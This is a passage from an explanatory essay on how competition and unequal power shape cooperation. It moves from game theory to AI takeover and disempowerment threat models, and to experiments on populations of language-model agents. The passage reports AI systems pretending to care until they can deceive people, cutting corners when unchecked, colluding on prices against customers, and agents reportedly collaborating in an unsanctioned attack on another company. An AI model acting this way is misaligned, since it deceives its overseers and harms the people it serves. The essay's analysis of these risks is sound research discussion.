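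0.8 × δ × (poorer player's income) ≥ 0.2 × (richer player's income).

When incomes are equal, a weight of 0.25 is enough for full cooperation. When one player has four times the other's income, the weight would have to be 1, and with any greater inequality full cooperation is impossible. The poorer player can threaten to stop contributing, but has too little to withhold for the threat to work.

Hauser and colleagues also found that some inequality can help. If one player's contributions are multiplied by 1.9 and the other's by 1.3, cooperation is easiest to sustain when the more productive player has about 2.2 times the other's income. In their online experiment, players produced the largest surplus when the more productive partner had more to give, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive partner had more. In some versions of the model, it can even be best to give some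 players no income. These players still benefit, but only because the rules divide the pot equally and no player can change them. Outside the laboratory, the rich and productive may be able to change the rules. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) reports another experiment, in which extortion strategies readily appeared once players differed in power.

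People who are weaker than a bully may be able to avoid him. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) simulated 20 individuals who visited one another and either fought over a resource or gave way. A convention, such as hosts always giving way to visitors, can prevent fights. The researchers then ranked the individuals and gave the higher-ranked one a payoff *f* whenever both fought. Giving way to a fighter earned a payoff of 0.4, so once *f* reached 0.4, the top individual did best by always fighting. At about 0.7, the convention collapsed, and the population split into a top half that always fought and a bottom half that always gave way.

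This happened when individuals met at random. When they could choose whom to visit, they avoided the bullies, and most of the population kept the convention however large *f* was. If rank also depended on past winnings, isolated bullies lost their power. Being able to leave can therefore protect people who cannot fight back. But bullies in the simulation earned income only from these encounters, and their victims always had someone else to visit. Slaves and farm animals cannot leave, and a master who can replace them loses little if one escapes.

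### People who can never contribute

Philosophers who explain justice as a system of mutual advantage face the vulnerability objection, that their account implies that we owe nothing to people who have nothing to withhold, such as someone severely disabled from birth. In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) distinguishes between being unable to contribute and being unable to threaten anyone. Slaves, for example, contribute a great deal but often cannot threaten their owners.

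Sugden describes a practice that could protect people who cannot contribute. In some British working-class communities before the welfare state, workers took up a collection whenever one of them was too ill to work. In his model, a worker who fails to contribute loses the right to help and regains it by contributing the next time. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf used a related model to argue that a system of mutual advantage can also cover people who never contribute.

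Suppose there are ten workers, one of whom can never contribute. Each week one of the ten, chosen at random, is ill. Those who can contribute give 1 unit each, and every unit is worth 3 to the sick worker.

| Average gain per week | Collection for all ten | Collection only for the nine who can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker who can pay | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| The worker who cannot pay | 2.7 | 0 |

Both rules are stable if workers care enough about the future. Someone who skips a payment saves 1 but has a one-in-ten chance of falling ill the following week and losing help worth 24. So once everyone expects the more generous rule, selfish people will follow it. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the charge that mutual advantage *cannot* protect the vulnerable from the charge that it does not guarantee their protection. A possible case like this is enough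 to answer the first charge.

Eriksson makes a version of the second charge. The nine would each be 0.1 better off without the tenth, so selfish people writing the rules would leave him out. They would have good reason to cover temporary illness, since any of them could fall ill, but they could usually recognise a permanent disability and exclude anyone who had one. She adds that the right penalties can make almost any behaviour stable, as Boyd and Richerson also found.

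Sugden thinks the more generous rule could arise without selfishness. People who already believe that everyone who is well should contribute can easily come to add the condition *if they can*. Hume noticed that people tend to extend a general rule beyond the cases that gave rise to it. The nine might also think it inhumane to exclude a colleague for something that isn't his fault. A little kindness when people make the rule could then protect him for a long time, because self-interest would help keep the rule in force.

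Being kind costs the other workers little here because only one in ten cannot pay. If five of the ten could not pay, each of the other five would gain 0.3 a week by covering everyone and 0.8 by covering only themselves. The larger the share of people who cannot contribute, the more a group gains by leaving them out, and the faster it might outgrow a group that includes them.

### Millidge's argument about competing AI systems

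Humans might one day depend on AI systems much more powerful than themselves. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognisable Values?*, a talk in San Diego on 3 December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked what would happen to human values if there were trillions of such systems and none ruled the rest. He takes seriously Alexander's fear that AI systems could copy themselves so quickly that competition would become extreme, but he doubts that this would turn them all into identical machines for gaining resources.

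Millidge's first example is plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere but have evolved into many species. Energy spent on one ability is not available for others, so plankton specialise. When one species becomes common, others do well by evolving ways to counter it, a process biologists call frequency-dependent selection. He accepts that plankton presumably have no values, so the example shows only that competition can produce variety.

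Human values are his main evidence. Humans evolved under harsh competition and are still capable of love and kindness, so competition does not always destroy such things. He argues that it produced them, because individuals who work together can beat individuals who fight alone. Affection helps animals find allies. Anger makes people punish cheats. He thinks envy helps prevent anyone from becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Play and curiosity, which he also counts among the basic drives, lead animals to explore and learn. Cultures then turned these feelings into ideas such as charity, honour and justice, and eventually into moral philosophies and liberal democracy.

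Alexander, Buchanan and Powell all think that spare resources give humane values room to exist. Millidge is more skeptical. He thinks that values drift at random when competition relaxes, and that most possible directions are bad.

He does not expect cooperative values to evolve everywhere. He gives six conditions, and for most of them he describes how AI systems might differ from humans.

| Condition | Why it matters among humans | How AI systems might differ |
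|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain anyone who tries to dominate | One system might become stronger than all the others together |
| Dealings from which both sides can gain | Trade is usually better than fighting | A system that wants only paper clips may have little to trade with one that wants only staplers |
| Cheating and deception that people have to prevent | Much of morality serves to prevent them | Systems that can read one another's internal states might make cheating impossible |
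| Memory and reputation | People who cheat lose future partners | Better memories and longer lives could make reputation matter even more |
| Good communication | People can negotiate and make plans | Systems could pass their internal states directly to one another |
| Limited computing power | People follow simple rules, such as not stealing, because they cannot work out every case | Systems might calculate each time whether betrayal would pay |

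Better memory, communication and monitoring should make cooperation easier, and Millidge suspects that AI systems may cooperate far more than humans do. But he thinks that systems able to prevent all cheating, or to calculate the best moment for it, might no longer need much of what people call morality, including the feelings that support cooperation among humans. They could build something like a civilisation without values in the sense that moral philosophers mean.

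He distinguishes between being stronger than any other party and being stronger than all the others combined. Suppose the strongest of ten systems has 40 units of power and the other nine have 10 each. Together the nine have 90, enough to restrain the strongest. But if humanity has only 1 unit, the coalition can win without humans and doesn't need to consider what they want. Humans might become that weak without losing a war, if AI systems gradually took over the work and decisions that now give people influence.

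Minds might also merge. Millidge supposes that a merged mind would attract new members by offering values they could accept, much as liberalism allows people with different beliefs to work together. A LessWrong commenter on the transcript described one way this might work. Somebody who cares about staples and has 1% of the bargaining power could join a mind that cares about paper clips, and the new mind would care 99% about paper clips and 1% about staples. Under that formula, a merged mind would give no weight to the wishes of somebody with no bargaining power.

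Millidge says he has no good answers about what people should do. He suggests giving as many AI systems as possible values that are good for humans, so that these systems will cooperate against the rest. The values need to overlap enough but need not be identical. He also suggests connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part in an AI society. One commenter was surprised by that last suggestion and thought humans would be dead by then, because their habit of cooperating even when it does not benefit them would make them easy for fast, selfish replicators to exploit.

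### Friendship as a means and as an end

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that Millidge had conflated two distinctions. The first is between caring about a friend for the friend's own sake and behaving like a friend because it is useful. The second is between working out what is useful each time and relying on a habit formed earlier.

Habits can look like values because people follow them without thinking, but they are easy to give up. As a child, Byrnes learned to ask his parents to drive him places, and he stopped almost as soon as this no longer served him. An ally who calculates will betray you as soon as it is advantageous, and an ally who helps you out of habit may take slightly longer to consider it. Byrnes does not regard either as a real friend. He wants real friendship to exist in the distant future and would not be satisfied with useful alliances alone.

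Real friendship would lower the threshold for cooperation in the repeated game. Suppose again that the stronger side gets 4 without an agreement and the weaker gets 1, while both get 3 if they cooperate. If the stronger side values each unit the weaker receives at 0.6 of its own, cooperation is worth 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.8 to it, and going without an agreement is worth 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. Cheating is still worth 5, because the weaker side would get nothing. The threshold is then (5 − 4.8)/(5 − 4.6) = 0.5, the same as between selfish equals.

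If the stronger side's concern for the weaker side is below 0.5, it would still prefer no agreement to equal cooperation. If its concern is above about 0.67, it would cooperate even if the two never met again. A habit of cooperating doesn't protect the weaker side in this way, because it doesn't change what the stronger side wants.

Another commenter objected to calling the products of cooperation human values at all. Machines could have reputations, coalitions and even something like affection without including humans or any machine that can have experiences. Corporations already have identities and reputations and make agreements. The commenter is glad of this because it helps people coordinate, but does not care about corporations for their own sake and thinks a world containing only corporations would be dead. This example separates cooperation from humane values more sharply than slavery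 or conquest does, because such a world would have cooperation but nobody to commit or suffer cruelty.

Another commenter returned to Hume's example and suggested that competition had produced goodness among humans of similar power, but that humans' treatment of the other beings on the planet is not encouraging. People love their dogs, but they also kill tens of billions of chickens a year, most of them raised in crowded sheds. Chickens are extremely useful to people and, unlike Hume's imaginary creatures, cannot even form a plan to resist. Yet many countries have laws against cruelty to animals, although no animal could return the favour. Human kindness does sometimes extend to those without power, but it often gives way when it would make food more expensive.

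Millidge conceded much of this. One reply had used the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term "deep atheism" for the view that no natural force systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed, and said he claimed only that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution. He still thinks many starting points may lead to cooperation, but he granted that this cooperation need not involve humans or match the values people now think of as good.

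That answer preserves most of the explanation but not the reassuring conclusion. If Millidge is right about where kindness came from, the powerful have often been kind because they descend from creatures who needed one another. A powerful system with a different history might lack that inherited kindness.

### When a means becomes an end

Human evolution seems to have turned a means into an end. On Millidge's account, affection spread because it brought allies, but people who feel affection are not usually thinking about allies. Natural selection can only favour dispositions that work well enough on average across many situations. Liking companions for their own sake was simpler than calculating what each would be worth over thirty years, which our ancestors could hardly have done.

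Because the solution was crude, it also applied where it brought no advantage. People love adopted children, grieve for pets and send money to strangers abroad. Sugden's workers extend a rule about sick colleagues to one who can never pay. Gintis's hitchhiking norms spread in a similar way, since people who readily learn useful norms also learn some that disadvantage them. Much of what is humane in human behaviour may be a by-product like this, which benefits the powerless because the evolved tendency to help is not precisely limited to useful partners.

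Chance may also partly determine which ends result. A commenter who thinks human values are largely arbitrary suggested that evolution could have produced other tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Such creatures might cooperate as well as we do but feel strong loyalty to whoever shares their food and nothing for a stranger in pain.

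People sometimes seem to turn means into ends within a lifetime too, as when business partners become friends. This is compatible with Byrnes's view that merely useful habits stay fragile, because the partners already had a capacity for affection and came to feel it for each other over years of working together. An AI system that lacked this capacity might cooperate with humans for just as long and never come to care about them. Byrnes expects that a sufficiently capable system would not need an innate drive even for curiosity or play, because it could work out when exploring was useful and explore for that reason.

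AI systems could acquire kindness without repeating human evolution. Millidge points out that language models learn from a huge amount of human writing about kindness and justice, and he thinks this makes it much easier to teach them such values than to copy people's innate drives into them. A model that held these values as ends would not need humans to be its equals in order to treat them well. But the values would have come from human culture and the choices of the model's developers, and competition among AI systems would still determine whether models with those values prospered.

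Selection for cooperation might favour some humane values. An ally who cares about you for your own sake is safer than one who is waiting for a good moment to betray you, so partners should prefer the first if they can tell the two apart. Systems that can inspect one another's internal states might do this far better than humans can. However, partners are looking for loyalty to partners. A system that was sincerely devoted to everyone who could return its help, and indifferent to everyone else, would be just as attractive an ally as one that also cared about the powerless, and it would not have to use any resources to help them.

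## AI systems that cooperate with one another

AI systems that were loyal to every useful partner might build a peaceful and productive society that did not need people. Better coordination among them would not necessarily help, because coordination solves only some of the problems of competition. In a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of contest. In the first, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been, and everyone would welcome a way to avoid this. In the second, a party loses because its values are good, and its rivals are content with the result. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch doesn't distinguish the two clearly enough.

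Arms races, like the polluted lake in that essay, usually leave everyone worse off than an enforced agreement would. Carlsmith is optimistic that many such losses can be avoided, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make agreements easier to reach and keep. He is more worried about contests in which having good values is a handicap.

### When good values are a handicap

Some people doubt that such contests exist because they accept the strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever works for their rivals. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips competes with one whose goal is to help people flourish. Both can gather resources, trade and build defences in the same way. They differ only in what they eventually use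 their resources for.

The assumption fails if the winning strategy destroys what the good agent was competing for. Carlsmith imagines agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. Suppose two civilisations set out from neighbouring stars to settle 100 galaxies, and burning 60% of a galaxy's resources lets a civilisation travel to the next one 1% faster. On a journey of a million years, it would arrive about 10,000 years sooner, so if only one civilisation burns resources, it reaches every galaxy first.

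| | Galaxies settled | Resources left to use (in whole galaxies) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 each | 50 each |
| Both burn | 50 each | 20 each |
| Only one burns | 100 for the one that burns, 0 for the other | 40 for the one that burns, 0 for the other |

A civilisation that wants paper clips would agree to hold back, since it would have 50 galaxies' worth of metal instead of 20. Breaking the agreement would leave it with only 40. Locusts care only about how many galaxies they reach. An agreement gives them the same 50 galaxies as racing would, and breaking it gives them 100. A civilisation with good values could copy the locusts, but it would then burn most of the resources it wanted to use.

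One commenter on the talk thought this danger was limited, putting the chance that whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it with few resources at about 80%. In the example, such a defence would protect only the galaxies that the slower civilisation had already reached.

Good values may also be a handicap in more familiar ways. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer options than one that doesn't. An agent that checks whether its methods cause suffering may lose to one that ignores the question. Agents that want to protect biological humans have something fragile to defend, which their rivals do not. Carlsmith adds that the success of liberal democracies over the past hundred years is a small sample for judging which political systems compete best.

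When an audience member pressed him, Carlsmith admitted that he could pick whichever imaginary rival would win. Almost any set of values would lose to some conceivable opponent. The danger is real only if that opponent is likely to arise and grow.

Carlsmith also considers whether a world of locusts would be as bleak as it sounds. Locusts would need to build spaceships, so they would probably be highly intelligent. They might also be conscious, if consciousness comes with intelligence, and they might find it useful to cooperate. He thinks this offers only a little hope for love and friendship, and remarks that people aren't nice to the weak.

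### Restraining competition from above

Since locusts have no reason to accept an agreement, other agents would have to prevent them from being created or from growing powerful. They might ban the creation of minds with such values, or limit reproduction, weapons, technology or the settlement of space. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

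One difficulty is that the authorities would have to recognise dangerous values before they spread, without suppressing everything unfamiliar. They would also have to watch for changes in their own values, because people who seek power for some other purpose can come to value it for its own sake, and this may help them to rise. Kindness began as a way of finding allies and became an end in much the same way, but here the institution meant to prevent locust-like values would develop them itself.

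People who call for more control tend to picture an ideal version of it, but they may get a totalitarian or incompetent government instead. Even a mild authority might act like an old guild, keeping out newcomers and ending experiment and learning. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locusts. This would take less than a singleton that controls everything, but a ban on certain values would need enforcement almost everywhere.

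### Why AI systems might help one another but not people

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection could produce AI systems with bad values without anyone intending it. Selection requires only that designs vary, that new designs resemble old ones, and that some leave more copies than others. AI systems meet these conditions because companies release many designs, build new ones from old ones, and imitate what succeeds. Many generations of AI systems could pass within one human generation.

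Hendrycks expects selection to produce selfish AI systems, by which he means systems that behave in ways that spread their own design at the expense of others, whatever their intent. He asks whether the processes that made humans altruistic would also make AI systems altruistic towards humans.

One of these is kinship. Biologists summarise it in Hamilton's rule, which says that a gene for helping a relative spreads if

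*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the relative gains and *r* is how closely they are related. For full siblings, *r* is 0.5, so the gene spreads if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. For two exact copies of an AI system, *r* would be 1, and any help that did more good than harm could spread. Between an AI system and a human, *r* is 0, so no benefit would be large enough. Hendrycks points out that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that nobody would want AI systems to treat people as people treat cows.

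AI systems could also develop reciprocity with one another, since they could repay help and build reputations. Hendrycks observes that humans cooperate with one another all the time but rarely with ravens. AI systems would likewise reciprocate with people only as long as people had something to offer.

Selection between groups has the same limitation. A group of AI systems that includes humans will do better than one without them only if the humans contribute more than they use. Even if group selection made AI systems generous to one another, they might be hostile to outsiders, as chimpanzees are to neighbouring troops.

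Hendrycks also considers whether very intelligent systems might work out what is right. This would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, acting on them is good for humans, and systems that know them choose to act on them. A system trying to maximise pleasure, for example, might replace humans with machines that need less space and energy. Hendrycks has more hope for rewards and penalties, for giving AI systems something like a conscience, and for coalitions that restrain any system trying to dominate.

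### Could altruistic AI systems win?

In a comment on the forum page *AI and Evolution* (2023), EJT replied to Hendrycks by distinguishing caring about others from giving up reproductive success for them. Parents care about their children for the children's own sake, yet this care helps spread the parents' genes. Similarly, if people prefer to copy AI systems that seem to care about human welfare, caring would help a system spread.

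A selfish system might pretend to care, but to do so it would have to understand its situation, wait patiently and deceive people well. Developers might remove selfish systems before they could do all this.

EJT also thinks Hendrycks underrates group selection. Altruists do well when they can recognise one another and keep egoists out. AI systems might do this by reading one another's code. They would also have reason to make sure any systems they created shared their goals, so egoists would seldom arise inside the group. Groups of altruistic AI systems could then defeat groups of egoists more reliably than groups of human altruists can.

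This is a good argument that AI systems could sustain cooperation among themselves, but a weaker one that they would care for humans. A group that spent some of its resources on people would probably grow more slowly than an equally cooperative group that did not, and its share would shrink as the humane group's did in the earlier three-group example.

EJT also replies that systems that care about people could put everything into growth while competition was fierce, then turn to human welfare once it had eased. This approach, known as strategy stealing, might work for a group that wanted to create happy people in the distant future. It is harder for a group that wants to look after people who are already alive, because those people need food and protection in the meantime.

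Another commenter thought AI systems might keep helping people even when the systems no longer benefited from it. They might learn to be kind while they still needed humans and keep the habit, or learn a kindness towards one another that was broad enough to include humans. Some people similarly campaign against factory farming even though the animals cannot repay them, but factory farms remain common.

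### Breeding and domestication

Philosophers Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks moves from one meaning of natural selection to another. His three conditions hold even when somebody chooses which individuals reproduce, but his prediction of selfishness comes from wild animals, whose reproduction nobody controls. Dog breeders have selected for obedience and gentleness for generations, and have often killed dogs that attacked people. Friendliness helps a dog leave descendants, so selection can favour traits that are the opposite of selfish.

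People have so far selected AI systems more as breeders select dogs than as nature selects wolves. Developers decided what to build, test and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition between companies must make products more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced standards and accidents ruined reputations. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its developers understand much less about how it works. They compare these developers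 to early farmers, who bred useful crops without knowing about DNA but sometimes got poisonous ones.

Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and armies may want AI systems that are good at killing. A breeder's choices also serve the breeder, so systems that companies domesticate might obey the companies and harm everybody else.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human control and competed for resources. If such systems were intelligent enough, they might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would answer Hendrycks's argument but would do little to reassure people, because the planning would serve the systems' aims. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry also rejects the argument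 that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He thinks this argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on an economics blog, asks for a formal model in place of Hendrycks's verbal arguments. Even a very simple one can show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an AI system that cuts corners when nobody is checking gains 10% more users each year than an honest one. Each year, developers catch and withdraw a share *d* of its copies. It spreads at the honest system's expense if

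1.1 × (1 − *d*) > 1,

that is, if developers catch fewer than one copy in eleven. If cutting corners gave it a 50% advantage, they would have to catch more than one in three to stop it. Hendrycks expects the advantage to be large and detection to be poor. Boudry and Friederich expect customers, regulators and developers to keep the advantage small or detection good.

An experiment on market selection supports part of each view. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one that had a rewritten version of a successful agent's instructions.

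In one market, agents paid 500 units for each wrong answer, so they had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a fragment of text) they wrote. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version without payments, in which they replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

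| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents pay for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Agents pay for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents could not have planned these changes, because they had no memory and nobody told them the payment rules or how well they had done. Some of the improvement in the first market may have come from the rewriting, since accuracy also rose under random replacement, though not by a statistically significant amount. The collapse in the second market is clearer evidence of selection. In eight of the ten runs, every final agent descended from a single original agent.

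As Boudry and Friederich would expect, the outcome depended on what the market paid for. Selecting for cheaper agents also made them less accurate, though nobody had selected for wrong answers, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. Selecting AI systems for profit could remove honesty or concern for people in the same way, if those traits happen to go with something expensive.

### Institutions that need people

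People might not have to compete with AI systems for work. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard provides the strength, but the parents' love determines how the guard uses it. Similarly, people who could no longer earn a living might do well if AI workers served their interests.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives reasons to doubt that this arrangement would last. Companies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, people could gradually lose their influence over the institutions they live under. This could happen without an AI rebellion or a sudden leap in AI abilities.

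Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work. A general strike could quickly force it to negotiate. If taxes on automated companies later provide 95% of its revenue, the same strike would threaten only 5%. The government might still treat people well, but it would no longer depend on them, just as the Ethiopian plantation owners in Alexander's essay would no longer depend on their workers if someone invented a machine to pick the coffee.

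Cooperation could improve throughout this process. Ministries, banks and companies run by AI systems might share information more readily and keep agreements more reliably than those run by people. Citizens would lose influence because these institutions would work well without them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. A slow decline would give people time to notice it and use their votes, and they would have the most leverage at the start. But a country that slowed technological progress on its own might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing the decline would require international coordination, extensive regulation and much more research.

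### Experiments with populations of language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied whether groups of language models form conventions. In the main experiment, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could remember only its last five meetings, and its instructions did not mention a wider population.

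The whole group settled on one name with all four language models tested, and within about 15 rounds with three of them. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. But the groups didn't choose all names equally often, even when individual agents had no preference at the start. In one test with the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time at their first meeting, indistinguishable from chance. By their third meeting they chose it 56.3% of the time, and the group then tended to settle on M. The agents reacted differently to the same pattern of successes and failures depending on which letter had succeeded.

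Developers who test one agent at a time could therefore miss a bias that appears only in a group. Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different name, to see how many it would take to overturn a convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the language model and the name. In one case, the group abandoned its convention without any such agents.

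These agents coordinated without making sacrifices for one another, since matching a partner's choice was in each agent's own interest. The letter they chose also did not matter to anyone outside the game.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether AI agents would give up resources to benefit others. It is an early study, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. In each round, one member of a pair could give up some of its units, and the other received twice that amount. The two would never meet again, but donors could see how generous the recipient had recently been. After each generation, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. The study ran this process five times with each model,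 for ten generations each time.

Only agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average. One typical strategy from their first generation opened by giving 40%, and one from the tenth opened with 62%. A typical opening gift from agents based on GPT-4o fell from 20% to 6%. Even with Claude, cooperation failed to develop in two of the five runs. These began with average donations of 44% and 47%, while the three successful runs began with 50% or more. Vallinder and Hughes suggest there may be a threshold below which cooperation cannot develop, but five runs are too few to establish one.

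Selection may not explain the whole increase. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so the model may simply tend to write generous strategies. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a version without selection, though Pilgrim and colleagues later did.

In one version of the experiment, agents could spend units to take away twice as many from another agent. Claude agents used this punishment in only 0.06% of encounters and ended up with more units than they did without the option. Agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash used it in 14% of encounters and ended up with considerably fewer.

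Cooperation seems harder to sustain in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three newer models to write strategies for three games, telling them to be either selfish or public-spirited. The models then turned their strategies into 9,216 programs. In simulations of 512 users, the programs played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64, and users whose programs earned less tended to switch to the model and attitude of someone who earned more.

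In groups of 64, selfish programs came to dominate and total earnings were low, while in groups of four, selection between groups preserved some cooperation. Size matters because contributing to the public goods game loses a player more in a larger group. Each unit contributed is doubled and split equally among the whole group, so the contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four, for a loss of 0.5, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, for a loss of about 0.97.

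Random groups of four also differ from one another more than random groups of 64 do. About 25% of the variation among players is between groups when groups have four members, but only 1.6% when they have 64. Under the rule derived earlier from Price's equation, this share would have to exceed 50% for selection to favor players who always contribute in this game. Even in small groups, cooperation therefore requires strategies that respond to what others did in earlier rounds.

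Willis and colleagues also measured the players' total earnings, which represent the welfare of the programs' users. This comes closer to measuring benefit to humans, but it leaves out everyone who isn't a user. In one game, players take wood from a forest that grows back if they leave enough standing. If everyone shows restraint for all 20 rounds, each player earns 40. If they do so for 19 rounds and then cut down the entire forest, each earns 42. The researchers count this as the best possible result, because nobody in the game needs the forest afterwards.

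Real cooperation among AI agents can harm outsiders more directly. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Tian (2026) in which two selling agents used shared strategic advice to collude on prices at their customers' expense. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had worked together in an attack on another company, Hugging Face, in ways their developers had not sanctioned.

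| Experiment | Did it measure cooperation? | Did it measure benefit to humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | Only coordination, without sacrifice | No |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Yes | No |
| Willis and colleagues | Yes | Only as earnings for the agents' users |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | No | Only as accurate answers for customers |

Vallinder and Hughes ask how developers could create agents that cooperate when this benefits society but refuse to collude against people. To test whether selection favours such agents, researchers would need to include people whom the agents could help or harm but who could do nothing in return. In the forest game, for example, they could add a village downstream that floods if the players cut down the trees. If agents that spared the village earned less, researchers could see how long this restraint lasted once users began to copy the agents that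 earned most.
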